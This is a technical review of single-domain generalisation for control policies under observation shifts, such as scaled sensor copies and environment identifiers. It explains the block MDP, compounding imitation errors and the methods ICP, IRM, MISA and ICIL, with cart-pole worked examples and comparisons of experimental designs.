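# Single-domain generalisation in sequential decision making: policies trained in one environment and tested under changed observations

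## Background: one training environment, changed observations at test

Single-domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from only one environment so that it performs well in others. In sequential decision making, the model is a controller that acts repeatedly, and its actions affect what happens next. The other environments may differ from the training environment only in the controller's observations. For example, a robot's body, task and physics stay the same, but someone has recalibrated a sensor, added an input or moved the camera.

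Cart-pole is a small standard example. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged to its top, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. Four numbers describe the situation at any moment: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

### Policies and how they learn

Those four numbers make up the state, which is everything about the present that affects what happens next. The observation is what the controller receives, which may be the four numbers themselves, a distorted version of them, or a camera image. An action is a push. After each action the environment gives a reward, which is a score such as 1 for every time step with the pole up. The return is the sum of rewards over a run. For tasks without a fixed end, researchers usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, so that the sum stays finite.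 The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is now usually a neural network.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes these parts using the field's usual formalism, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states, the actions, the reward function, the distribution of starting states, and the dynamics, meaning the probability of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s.

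The two main ways to train a policy are reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the environment provides rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to a high return more likely. Behaviour cloning needs no rewards. An expert, human or machine, performs the task while someone records the observations and the expert's actions. A supervised learning algorithm then fits the policy to predict the expert's action from the observation.

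### Where the name comes from, and what it excludes

The name belongs to image classification. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, trained image models on a single source of data and tested them on handwritten digits and street scenes from other sources. Their motive was practical. Every combination of robot, task and camera set-up produces its own distribution of images, and nobody can list the combinations before deployment. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, put the name in their title and stated the problem in the form it still has, with one source domain for training and many unseen target domains for testing. ("Domain" and "environment" mean the same thing: one setting of a task, with its own way of producing observations.)

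Later definitions also concern images. Yan, Heidari and Guo (2025) use essentially the same definition in *Single Domain Generalization with Adversarial Memory*. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) includes a method in its definition, which is to perform well on all unseen domains by generating images in diverse styles. For control, the definition is better without that method, since generating extra data is only one of several proposed approaches.

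Two related problems give the learner data from more than one domain. Domain adaptation supplies some data from the test domain, labelled or not. Ordinary domain generalisation supplies no test data but several training domains. The survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) explains that a model can then discover patterns that stay stable across the training domains, and that these patterns carry over better to a new one. A learner with only one training domain cannot compare domains to find such patterns. A second survey, *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), treats single-domain generalisation as the case M = 1 of its general definition, where M is the number of training domains, and rates it harder because the training data are less diverse.

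For policies, the matching test regime is zero-shot evaluation, which Kirk and colleagues define as allowing no additional training in the test environment and no data from it. A policy with memory may still adapt within a single run, but it may not learn across runs. Their survey also sorts benchmarks by how many environments the training may use. Among benchmarks whose levels a program builds from a random seed, they found none that used a single level for training and the rest for testing, which they attributed to the likely difficulty of that setup.

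"Generalisation" also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, which is coping with unfamiliar states inside one environment. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that overfitting therefore has two senses for a policy. For example, a cart-pole policy whose training runs all stayed near the middle of the track may fail near the ends, even if its sensors stay the same.

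### The block MDP: one hidden state, many ways of observing it

Nothing can generalise to arbitrary environments. As Kirk and colleagues note, it is easy to design families of environments in which training in some gives no help at all in others, so every method rests on an assumption about what the environments share. The assumption that fits changed observations is the block MDP. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, extended it from a single environment to a family of them. All environments in the family share a hidden (latent) state s, the dynamics p(s'|s, a) and the reward. Each environment e has its own observation function:

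x = q_e(s, η)

Here x is the observation and η is random noise that does not affect the reward. An observation shift is a change in q_e with everything else held fixed.

Two environments can also differ in ways other than their observations. In the cart-pole task, a heavier pole changes the dynamics, an instruction to hold the cart at the left end of the track changes the reward, and starting each run with the pole hanging down changes the distribution of starting states. Real deployments tend to combine several kinds of change. When a policy moves from a simulator to a physical robot, the dynamics, the observations and the range of states generally all change, and only the goal is likely to stay the same. But sometimes only the observations change. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023) lists sensors fitted in slightly different positions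 on cars, changed camera calibration, upgraded sensor types, and calibration that drifts with wear.

Because the environments share the same state, dynamics and reward, a policy that chose its actions from s would perform equally well in all of them. The only difficulty is using x to recover whatever part of s the task needs.

Whether that is possible depends on the condition that gives the block MDP its name, which is that each observation can come from only one state. Zhang and colleagues also require this across environments, so if an observation can arise from s in one environment and from s' in another, s and s' must be the same state. Without this condition, identical observations can require different actions.

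### Three kinds of observation shift

*Sensor rescaling* multiplies an original reading, so that no unscaled version remains. Suppose the angle sensor reported 0.05 for a certain tilt during training and now reports 0.10 for the same tilt. A policy that pushes in proportion to the reading now pushes twice as hard as it should. Rescaling also violates the block condition, because a reading of 0.10 means one tilt in the old environment and half that tilt in the new one, so a single observation is not enough to determine the tilt. A policy with memory might work out the factor from how the readings respond to its own pushes, and a policy that received the factor as an input could divide by it. Mahajan and Zhang assume that the agent observes the parameter describing the shift.

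*Added inputs whose values change* leave the original readings intact. An input that the task does not need is called a distractor feature, whether or not it correlates with the right action. Examples include a scaled copy, which is a state variable times a factor that differs between environments, and an environment identifier, a label that stays constant within each environment. Zhang and colleagues appended both to a cart-pole task. If a policy draws half its push from the true angle and half from a copy with factor 1, changing the factor to 3 at test doubles the push (0.5 + 1.5), the same error as in the rescaling example. Unlike in that example, the block condition still holds because the true angle is still among the inputs, and a policy that used only the original readings would be unaffected.

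*Changed images* arise when the policy receives camera images instead of numbers. The wall behind the cart may change from grey to blue, or someone may move the camera. No single pixel corresponds to the pole's angle, so the policy has to extract the state as well as ignore the scenery. Bertoin and Rachelson cite work by Song and colleagues in which policies trained on platform video games such as Sonic attended to scenery that happened to correlate with progress through the level. Mahajan and Zhang argue that views of ordinary objects from different angles tend to satisfy the block condition. If the camera slides sideways along the track, the condition seems to require a fixed landmark in the image, since otherwise the same image could show the cart in two different places.

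### Return, gap and normalised return

The basic evaluation runs the finished policy in the environment where it trained and again in the shifted one, and compares the average returns. The difference is the generalisation gap:

gap = return in the training environment − return in the shifted environment

Raw returns depend on the task's reward scale, so researchers often normalise them:

normalised return = (policy's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

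A policy that acts at random scores 0 and the expert scores 1. *D4RL* (2020), a benchmark of recorded datasets for training policies, uses this formula multiplied by 100, and recent imitation-learning work such as *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) still reports results that way. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 1. For example, a policy that always pushes left may well do worse than random.

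Suppose random pushing earns 50 on cart-pole and the expert earns 850. A policy that earns 770 in training and 250 after the shift has normalised returns of 0.9 and 0.25, and a gap of 0.65. A second policy that earns 130 in both environments has a gap of zero but is nearly useless, since its normalised return is only 0.1. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues recommend the gap only as a supplement to test performance. They allow that a user may sometimes prefer the policy with the smaller gap, even if its expected return is somewhat lower, to be more confident that performance in deployment will resemble performance in training.

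The size of a gap may mean little if the reward functions in training and test are not comparable. This problem does not arise with a pure observation shift, because the reward is the same in both environments. An expert working from the true state also earns the same return in both, so normalised scores of 0 and 1 mean the same thing in training and test.

### Why small action errors grow

Unlike an image classifier's mistake, a policy's mistake changes the inputs it receives next. For example, if a policy trained on an expert's demonstrations of balancing a pole pushes slightly too hard, the pole swings to an angle that the expert never let it reach. The training data contain few examples of what to do there, so the next push is probably worse.

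*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step on the states the expert visits, and a run lasts T steps with a loss of at most 1 per step, the policy's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. This is because the first mistake can come at any of T steps, each with probability about ε, and in the worst case it spoils all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and a run of 1,000 steps, the bound is 100, whereas independent mistakes would add up to 0.1 on average.

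This is a worst case, but some problems reach it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to the learner's "inability to get back on track" and proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm avoids it, even one that can ask the expert for advice during training. Ross and colleagues assume that the expert could recover from the learner's errors within a few steps, and show that the extra cost then grows only in proportion to T if training collects the expert's advice in the states the learner itself reaches.

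Those results apply better to discrete actions than to continuous ones, such as the force of a push. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the physical system is stable. The same paper identifies expert data that cover the states well as one way to avoid this growth, and gives preliminary evidence that more complex kinds of policy may be another. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives less reason to expect that changing the learning procedure alone will help, and studies changes to how the policy executes its actions and how the data are collected.

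All of this concerns a policy that runs in the environment it was trained in. An observation shift makes things worse from the first step, because the inputs are unfamiliar before the policy has made any mistake. It also means that accuracy on recorded data is a poor stand-in for return. In their imitation experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the camera angle on a simulated running robot and measured the error in predicting the expert's actions. This error is ε under the shift, but it does not measure how far the robot would have run.

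### Causal graphs, interventions and conditional independence

Much of the disagreement over single-domain generalisation is about which inputs a policy should use, and the vocabulary for discussing it comes from causal inference. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In an MDP, arrows run from the current state and action to the next state and the reward. Zhang and colleagues use cart-pole to show that a state variable can matter without directly influencing the current reward. Position and angle are enough to predict the current reward, but the velocities determine future positions and angles, so predicting the return takes all four variables. The state variables that matter are those with a path of arrows, of any length, to the reward.

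A causal feature is an input that the right action depends on. A spurious feature predicts the right action in the training data but has no influence on it. For example, a warning lamp might light up whenever the pole tilts past a certain angle. When the lamp is on, the expert pushes hard because the tilt is large. A cloned policy may learn to use the lamp even though the expert never looks at it.

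An intervention sets a variable from outside, or changes the mechanism that determines its value, and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Unscrewing the bulb is an intervention, after which the expert acts as before but the policy that relied on the lamp pushes too weakly. Zhang and colleagues model each new environment as an intervention on one observed variable, so they can treat data from several environments somewhat like experimental results.

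Even with the bulb left in, recordings from a single environment can help identify the causal feature. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither helps to predict the other. Once the angle is known, the lamp doesn't help to predict the expert's push. But among moments when the lamp is on, the angle still helps to predict how hard the expert pushes. This asymmetry suggests that the angle is the causal feature.

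Inferring arrows from such patterns also requires assuming faithfulness, which means that every conditional independence in the data results from the structure of the causal graph, not from coincidence. This assumption would fail if, for example, tilting the pole warmed the motor by one route and cooled it by exactly as much by another. The data would then show no link between tilt and temperature, although the graph has two paths between them.

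## How tests with scaled copies and environment identifiers are built

An observation shift is easy to create in simulation. The experimenter leaves the simulator alone and changes only the numbers that reach the policy. A few lines of code between the two are enough. At every time step they take the state variables, multiply some of them by a factor, and append the products to the list, followed by a label for the environment. The policy then receives

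x = (s₁, …, sₙ, k·sᵢ, k·sⱼ, …, d)

where s₁ to sₙ are the original state variables, k·sᵢ, k·sⱼ and so on are the scaled copies, and d is the environment identifier. Moving to another environment means changing only k and d.

A policy that ignores the added variables loses no information it needs, because the observation still includes the original ones. Anyone repeating the test can easily check their code by training a policy on the original variables alone. Its average return should be the same in every environment, apart from random variation.

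A scaled copy is an awkward distractor because it is so informative. It changes with the state and responds to the policy's actions just as the original does, and at a factor of 1 the two are identical. An expert's actions correlate as strongly with the copy as with the original. The copy is spurious only in the causal sense, because changing the factor would not change the expert's actions.

### One cart-pole observation in three environments

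For example, the cart might be 0.20 metres right of centre and moving left at 0.30 metres per second, while the pole leans 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the right and is falling further that way at 0.40 radians per second. In this example, the experimenter copies the last three of these four variables and labels the training environment 0 and two test environments 1 and 2.

| Input | Training, factor 1 | Test, factor 3 | Test, factor −0.5 |
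|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cart velocity | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Pole angle | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pole angular velocity | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Copy of cart velocity | −0.30 | −0.90 | 0.15 |
| Copy of pole angle | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.025 |
| Copy of pole angular velocity | 0.40 | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| Environment identifier | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In all three environments the correct action is to push the cart to the right, under the falling pole, and the first four rows are enough to determine this. A policy that had learned to read the pole's state from the copies would also push right in training. At a factor of −0.5, though, the copies show a pole leaning and falling to the left, so the same policy would push left.

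With one training environment, the identifier never varies, so a network can't learn anything from it. But the network's weights on that input start at random values, and training does little to remove them. A weight w on a constant identifier d adds the same amount, w·d, to every calculation, and the rest of the network can compensate for it. When the identifier changes to d′, the sum shifts by w(d′ − d), and the rest of the network doesn't compensate for that shift. If the identifier is 0 in training, as in the table, ordinary gradient training never changes the weight, because each update is proportional to the input.

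### Cart-pole with a noisy original

Zhang and colleagues built their version on cart-pole swing-up, a task from the DeepMind Control Suite of simulated physics problems. The pole starts out hanging down, and the policy has to swing it up and keep it there. They trained the policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a policy together with an estimate of its future return. The two training environments had factors 1 and 2, and the test environment had factor 3. They measured the generalisation gap over 10 runs that differed only in their random seeds.

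The paper's main text describes several added dimensions that are multiples of the state. The appendix lists two added inputs, one scaled copy of the last state variable and one identifier. In the suite's cart-pole, the last variable is the pole's angular velocity.

They also add Gaussian noise, N(0, 0.01), to the original variable and leave the copy clean. Their wording suggests that only the variable they copied gets the noise, not the whole state. Anyone repeating the test has to decide whether 0.01 is the variance or the standard deviation. In the usual notation it is the variance, so the standard deviation is 0.1. Using 0.01 as the standard deviation would make the noise ten times smaller.

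The noise is meant to make the copy the better sensor during training, so that the learner has reason to rely on it. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from Arjovsky and colleagues' work on invariant risk minimisation, a method for learning from several environments. That work added noise to the labels to make its task harder.

A small calculation shows why the noise matters. Suppose the right push equals the true angular velocity s, and a linear policy computes

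push = w₁·(s + noise) + w₂·k·s

Without noise, the policy is exactly right in both training environments only if w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The only solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so training at two factors makes the policy ignore the copy. If the noise has a tenth of the variance of s, a least-squares fit to equal amounts of data from the two environments gives w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.3. On average, this policy pushes at 0.8 times the right strength at factor 1 and 1.1 times at factor 2. Those errors are tolerable, but at factor 3 it pushes 1.4 times as hard as it should.

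A neural network can exploit the copy more fully because it also receives the identifier. It can learn to use the copy unchanged under the first label and halve it under the second, which gives an exact reading in both training environments and makes the noisy original unnecessary. Under a third label, the network has not learned what to divide the copy by.

The noise is only one source of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues also ran the test without it and report that ordinary soft actor-critic, trained on both environments, still failed. The linear calculation shows that a solution without the copy exists and fits the training data perfectly, but not that a network trained by trial and error will find it.

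With noise, a policy that uses only the original variables performs slightly worse than it could, because the scaled copy could provide a slightly better reading. Its performance is still the same in every environment, but a policy that knew the scaling factor could do better, even at test. The noise also means that the original variables no longer satisfy the block condition by themselves, since one noisy reading can come from more than one true velocity.

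### The same additions in recorded demonstrations

Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, moved the design from reinforcement learning to imitation. The learner has only an expert's recordings, and it can't try anything out in the environment before the test. They used three tasks from OpenAI Gym, a library of standard control problems:

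- CartPole, where the policy chooses between a push to the left and a push to the right.
- Acrobot, a two-link arm that hangs from a pivot and has to swing its free end above a line.
- LunarLander, where the policy fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down on a pad.

The experts were policies that other developers had already trained by reinforcement learning. They acted on the original variables and never received the copies or the identifier. This makes the data easy to produce, because the experimenter can compute copies with any scaling factor from one recording, and the expert's actions are still correct.

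In each task, Bica and colleagues copied the last three state variables. For CartPole, these are the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity, as in the table above. For LunarLander, they are the craft's angular velocity and two indicators of whether each leg is touching the ground. For Acrobot, the paper lists the cosine of the second joint's angle and the two joint velocities. But the third-to-last variable in Gym's ordering is the sine of that angle, so anyone replicating the test has to choose between copying the variables the paper lists and copying the last three.

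The training demonstrations came from two environments, with factors 1 and 2. Bica and colleagues drew the test factors from U(−1, 1), where every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely. Every test factor is therefore below the training factors, and about half reverse the sign of the copy. The −0.5 column of the table shows one possible draw. The paper uses the plural "factors" for a single test environment, which suggests a separate draw for each copy.

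They mention no noise on the original variables when describing the environments. If there was none, the calculation above implies that a linear policy fitted to demonstrations at both factors would gain nothing from the copies. Even so, they found that networks trained by plain behaviour cloning on CartPole relied on the copies.

Each learner received 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 demonstrated runs from each training environment. Bica and colleagues then ran the learned policy for 300 episodes in the test environment and averaged the return. They repeated the whole procedure 10 times, with new demonstrations and new test factors each time.

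They reported normalised returns, and the two reference points differ a lot from task to task:

| Task | Original variables | Random policy's return | Expert's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 19 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 6 | −440 | −87 |
| LunarLander | 8 | −452 | 272 |

A further CartPole experiment varied the number of added variables from 3 to 12, with five demonstrations from each training environment. Since only the last three state variables were still copied, the larger sets must contain several copies of each. An image version used BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. The training frames were rotated 10 degrees to the left in one environment and 10 degrees to the right in the other, and the test frames were upright.

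### One training environment

In *DIGIC*, Chen, Liang and Lin (2024) turned this into a test of single-domain generalisation. They constructed the observations as Bica and colleagues describe, but collected all the demonstrations in one environment and tested the policy in another with different factors.

Every copy in the training data is now the same multiple of its original at every time step, and the identifier is a constant. The two equations for w₁ and w₂ therefore reduce to one, w₁ + k·w₂ = 1, which infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy.

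Chen and colleagues used six Gym tasks, each with one identifier. Acrobot and Lunar Lander, both kept from the earlier test, have three copies each. Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, has one. The other three tasks use simulated robots. The one-legged Hopper has one copied variable, the four-legged Ant has three copies, and the two-legged Half Cheetah has five. The robots need continuous motor commands, so small errors in an input can cause small errors in the action at every step. When a policy chooses from only a few discrete actions, an input error often leaves the choice unchanged.

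The main text of *DIGIC* gives the number of copied variables but doesn't name them, and it omits the scaling factors and the coding of the identifier. Chen and colleagues leave implementation details to an appendix, so someone working from the main text alone could repeat the design but not the exact test.

They ran each policy for 100 trajectories in both the original and the shifted environment, and repeated this 10 times per task. They measured the average total reward, without normalising it, at successive stages of training, with the expert and a random policy as references.

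### The three versions compared

| | Zhang and colleagues | Bica and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Cart-pole swing-up | Acrobot, CartPole, LunarLander | Mountain Car, Acrobot, Lunar Lander, Hopper, Ant, Half Cheetah |
| Learning from | Rewards | Expert demonstrations | Expert demonstrations |
| Added inputs | 1 scaled copy, 1 identifier | 3 scaled copies, 1 identifier | 1 to 5 scaled copies, 1 identifier |
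| Noise on originals | N(0, 0.01), plus a version without noise | None described | None described |
| Training factors | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | One environment; factors not in main text |
| Test factors | 3 | Drawn from U(−1, 1) | Different from training; values not in main text |
| Measure | Generalisation gap | Normalised return | Average total reward |
| Runs | 10 seeds | 10 runs of 300 episodes | 10 runs of 100 trajectories |

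Zhang et al. and Bica et al. don't specify how the identifier is coded either, and there are at least two natural choices. The experimenter can number the environments and use the number as a single input, as in the cart-pole example. At test time, this input takes a value outside the training range, and the size of the resulting error depends partly on how large a number the experimenter chose. Alternatively, each environment can have its own input, which is 1 in that environment and 0 elsewhere. The test environment's input is then 0 throughout training, so the network's weights on it are still random when it becomes 1 at test time.

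The identifier also differs from the domain labels that some training algorithms use. A domain label records which environment a piece of training data came from so that the algorithm can compare environments, and the policy need not receive it. In these tests, the identifier is an input to the policy, which performs best when its actions do not depend on it. Zhang and colleagues' method uses both. Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues (2024) also test imitation policies for zero-shot generalisation with spurious features, but their method needs no domain labels.

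### Related designs

Other tests also add unneeded inputs but change how those inputs relate to the action. The mildest addition is pure noise, drawn afresh at every step. The policy gains nothing from using it in training, but it can still hurt performance because a model fitted to limited data rarely gives a useless input a weight of exactly zero. In a small linear experiment, Zhang and colleagues set an irrelevant variable to new values at test and found that the prediction error could grow without limit.

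Tests also commonly add the expert's previous action to the policy's input. Experts tend to repeat an action over several time steps, so the previous action predicts the next one well, and a cloned policy may learn to repeat it. When that policy runs by itself, the input contains its own previous action, so it can get stuck repeating a mistake. Unlike a scaled copy, the previous action can cause failure even when the environment stays the same.

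Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with several training environments and an additional spurious feature that stayed the same in all of them, so comparing environments could not show that it was spurious.

A fourth design makes the added feature agree with the action at a set probability. Bica and colleagues did this with records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients, where the action is whether to put a patient on a ventilator. They added 20 artificial features to the original 208 inputs, which were 52 clinical measurements from each of the last four hours. Each artificial feature matched the doctor's decision with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 at test, with 2,000 patients in each environment. Because there are only two possible decisions, a policy that did the opposite of what a feature indicated would be right 90% or 80% of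 the time in training but 20% of the time at test. Nobody can rerun a patient's stay under a different policy, so they measured agreement with the doctors' recorded decisions instead of return.

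## The view that several training environments are needed

The argument for several training environments is that a learner with only one has nothing to compare it with. Some relations in the data come from how the expert decides and others from how the sensors were set up, and both can look equally reliable. More recordings from the same set-up only make the estimates of both more precise. If someone changes the sensors and records the same expert again, only the relations that depended on the sensors change.

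### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this comparison into a statistical procedure. They start from a property of causal models: the distribution of a variable given all its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on anything except that variable. In the linear version, they assume that in every environment e

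Y^e = μ + X^e γ* + ε^e

Here Y^e is the target (for imitation, the expert's push), X^e is the list of inputs, μ is a constant, and the coefficients γ* are non-zero only for the causal inputs. The noise ε^e is independent of the causal inputs and has the same distribution in every environment. The inputs may have any distribution.

The procedure then has three steps:

1. Take every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, and test whether a single set of coefficients and a single noise distribution fit all the environments.
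2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report only the inputs that appear in every remaining subset.

For example, suppose the warning lamp from the background section responds only to tilts to the right, and the expert pushes in proportion to the tilt. In a second environment, the lamp's threshold is 6 degrees instead of 3, and the runs start with the pole tilted further.

| Subset | Comparison of the two environments | Result |
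|---|---|---|
| No inputs | Pushes vary more in the second | Fails |
| Lamp | A lit lamp goes with a harder push in the second | Fails |
| Angle | Same ratio of push to angle | Passes |
| Angle and lamp | Same ratio, with zero weight on the lamp | Passes |

The angle is the only input that appears in both surviving subsets, so the procedure returns it alone. If each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the returned set contains no false causes with probability at least 1 − α, though it may leave out true ones.

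With only one environment, the empty subset always passes because there is no second distribution of pushes to compare with the first. The procedure therefore returns nothing, and Peters and colleagues draw no conclusion about which inputs are causal.

The procedure fails in the same way under a pure observation shift. If only the lamp's threshold had changed, the expert would have visited the same states and made the same pushes in both environments, so the empty subset would have passed again. Invariant causal prediction, applied strictly to the recorded demonstrations with scaled copies, would therefore select no inputs, however many factors the training data covered. Later methods avoid this by looking for the invariant relation that predicts best rather than for what all the invariant relations share.

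Zhang and colleagues applied the original procedure to control, in a linear version of their method. They first use it to find the causes of the reward, then the causes of those causes, and so on until they find no new ones. On a toy system with three variables, the procedure correctly identified the two causal variables, and a predictor that used only those had no error in new environments. But the three training environments differed in the noise on all three variables, including the causal ones, so they differed by more than an observation shift. The computation needed for the search also grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

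### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing subsets doesn't work for camera images, where no single pixel is a cause of anything. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces the choice of inputs with a learned representation φ, a function that turns the raw input into a list of features. The objective is

minimise over φ and w: Σ_e R^e(w·φ(X^e))

subject to: for every training environment e, w minimises R^e(w̄·φ(X^e)) over all w̄

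R^e is the average error in environment e, and w is a linear predictor on top of the features. IRM looks for features and one shared predictor with low total error, such that refitting the predictor to any one environment would not lower the error there. If the features included the lamp, its best weight would differ between the two thresholds and no shared predictor could be the best in both, so the features have to leave the lamp out.

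With one training environment, the constraint only requires w to be the best predictor in that environment. Ordinary training already optimises for that, so IRM becomes ordinary training.

The constraint is itself a minimisation problem, which makes the whole objective hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty. Bica and colleagues write it as

minimise over Φ: Σ_e R^e(Φ) + λ·‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖, evaluated at w = 1

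Φ now produces the prediction itself, and the gradient measures how quickly the error in environment e would fall if all the predictions were scaled slightly up or down. If neither would reduce the error, the penalty is zero. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

### MISA: a shared code and a separate one

Zhang and colleagues' method for images is called MISA, short for model-irrelevance state abstraction. It splits each observation into two codes, one meant for the hidden state and one for whatever is peculiar to the environment. Its parts are:

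- A shared encoder φ, the same network in every environment, which produces the state code.
- A separate encoder ψ^e for each environment, which produces the second code. A background colour, for instance, belongs there.
- Two dynamics models, which predict the next value of each code from its current value and the action. The model for the state code is shared, and each environment has its own model for the second code. A decoder combines the two predictions into a predicted next observation, whose squared error is J_D.
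- A reward model that uses only the state code and the action. Its squared error is J_R.
- A classifier C that predicts from the state code which environment an observation came from.

The full objective is

J_ALL = J_D + α_R·J_R − α_C·H(C(φ))

H is the entropy of the classifier's output, which is highest when the classifier gives every environment the same probability. The constants α_R and α_C set the weights. Because of the minus sign, minimising J_ALL trains the encoder to produce codes that contain no information about the environment. The classifier is trained at the same time on the opposite objective, identifying the environment correctly.

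In the scaled-copy test, one good solution puts the original variables in the state code and only the factor in the second code, so the decoder can rebuild the copies by multiplication. If the encoder put the copies in the state code instead, their values would be twice as large at factor 2 as at factor 1, and the classifier could often tell the environments apart. With one training environment, the classifier can output only one label. Its entropy is then zero whatever the encoder does, so nothing in the objective favours the originals over the copies.

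MISA's classifier term is stricter than IRM, because it compares the distributions of the encoded features across environments, whereas IRM compares only relations such as the ratio of push to angle. If the runs in one environment start with the pole leaning further, the true angle helps the classifier identify the environment, so the objective penalises the encoder for keeping the angle. MISA therefore works best when the environments differ only in their observations, a case in which invariant causal prediction identifies no causal variables.

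### What MISA achieved with two environments and with one

Zhang and colleagues first tested how well MISA predicts what happens next in Cheetah Run, a simulated running robot that the learner observes through a camera. The two training environments had different background colours, and the test used two new colours. MISA had the lowest error. A single model trained on the pooled data generalised to the new colours to some extent, but less well than MISA. IRM started with a much higher error that fell slowly, and the researchers found it "very brittle to tune in practice".

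They also trained MISA with only one background colour, and it did not generalise to new colours. Their explanation is that with one environment "there is no way to disentangle what is causal" from what isn't. The result supports only the narrower claim that MISA needs a second environment, because, as the entropy calculation shows, using one environment disables the only part of MISA that works against the background colour. It provides little evidence about methods that get their information elsewhere. The theoretical part of the paper makes a weaker claim, that learning the smallest sufficient representation from one environment "may not always be possible".

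In the imitation experiment with changed camera angles, every method's error in predicting the expert's actions grew at the new angle, but MISA's grew more slowly than that of a learner trained on one environment or on pooled data.

The reinforcement learning experiment used the cart-pole task with a scaled copy. MISA had a much smaller generalisation gap than soft actor-critic trained on the pooled data, and a smaller gap than soft actor-critic with an IRM penalty on its estimate of future return.

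It is unclear how much of this result comes from the classifier. A flexible encoder could use the identifier to undo the scaling, as the previous section described. The resulting code would fail at factor 3, but it would have the same distribution in both training environments, so the classifier could not tell them apart. The encoder in this experiment was a single linear layer, which cannot divide one input by a number that depends on another, so the architecture ruled out this shortcut even though the objective permits it.

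### ICIL: imitation without rewards

Bica and colleagues adapted MISA to recorded demonstrations in a method they call invariant causal imitation learning (ICIL). The demonstrations have no rewards to predict, so ICIL replaces the reward loss with a behaviour cloning loss on the state code. It keeps the encoders, the dynamics models and the environment classifier, and adds two terms.

In MISA, the environment-specific code can contain a second version of the state. To make the two codes independent, ICIL estimates the mutual information between them, which measures how much one code reveals about the other, and trains the encoders to reduce it. The estimate comes from another network that learns to distinguish real pairs of codes, taken from the same observation, from shuffled pairs.

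The other is meant to keep the imitator near states that the expert visited. Before the main training, a network learns an energy function that is low for observations like the expert's and high for others. During training, the policy picks an action, the dynamics models and decoder predict the next observation, and the energy of that prediction enters the policy's loss. The policy learns to avoid actions that lead to unfamiliar observations, which is a way to limit the growth of errors without any access to the real environment. The full loss is the sum

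L = L_π + L_dyn + L_inv + L_mi + L_energy

for cloning, dynamics, invariance, mutual information and energy.

Bica and colleagues compared ICIL with behaviour cloning and three more elaborate methods for learning from recordings. RCAL adds a penalty based on the rewards that a policy implies, ValueDICE matches the expert's distribution of states and actions, and EDM learns an energy model jointly with the policy. They also ran all four baselines with an IRMv1 penalty. On the Gym tasks, ICIL consistently had the highest normalised returns in the test environments. The IRMv1 penalty generally did not improve results and made training less stable.

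Two further CartPole experiments help explain the result. When Bica and colleagues removed one loss term at a time, performance suffered most without L_inv, the classifier term. This is the paper's best evidence for the multi-environment view, because L_inv does nothing when there is only one environment. When they increased the number of copies from 3 to 12, ICIL's returns held up, while those of behaviour cloning and EDM fell considerably.

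The test on intensive care records gave these results for predicting whether a doctor would put a patient on a ventilator:

| Method | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.783 | 0.762 |
| Behaviour cloning with IRMv1 | 0.791 | 0.767 |
| ValueDICE | 0.794 | 0.784 |
| ValueDICE with IRMv1 | 0.766 | 0.730 |
| ICIL | 0.855 | 0.856 |

(The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen ventilated case above a randomly chosen unventilated one.)

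ICIL scores clearly higher, but behaviour cloning's score of 0.783 is surprisingly high. If the 20 artificial features were independent, doing the opposite of what most of them indicated would have been right more than 99% of the time in training and almost always wrong at test. A cloned policy should have learned this rule, but a policy that relied heavily on it could not have scored so high.

One possible explanation is that when a feature did not copy the doctor's decision, it took a random value instead of the opposite one. The features would then have been only weakly informative in training and done little harm at test. Either way, it's unclear how much of ICIL's lead comes from ignoring them.

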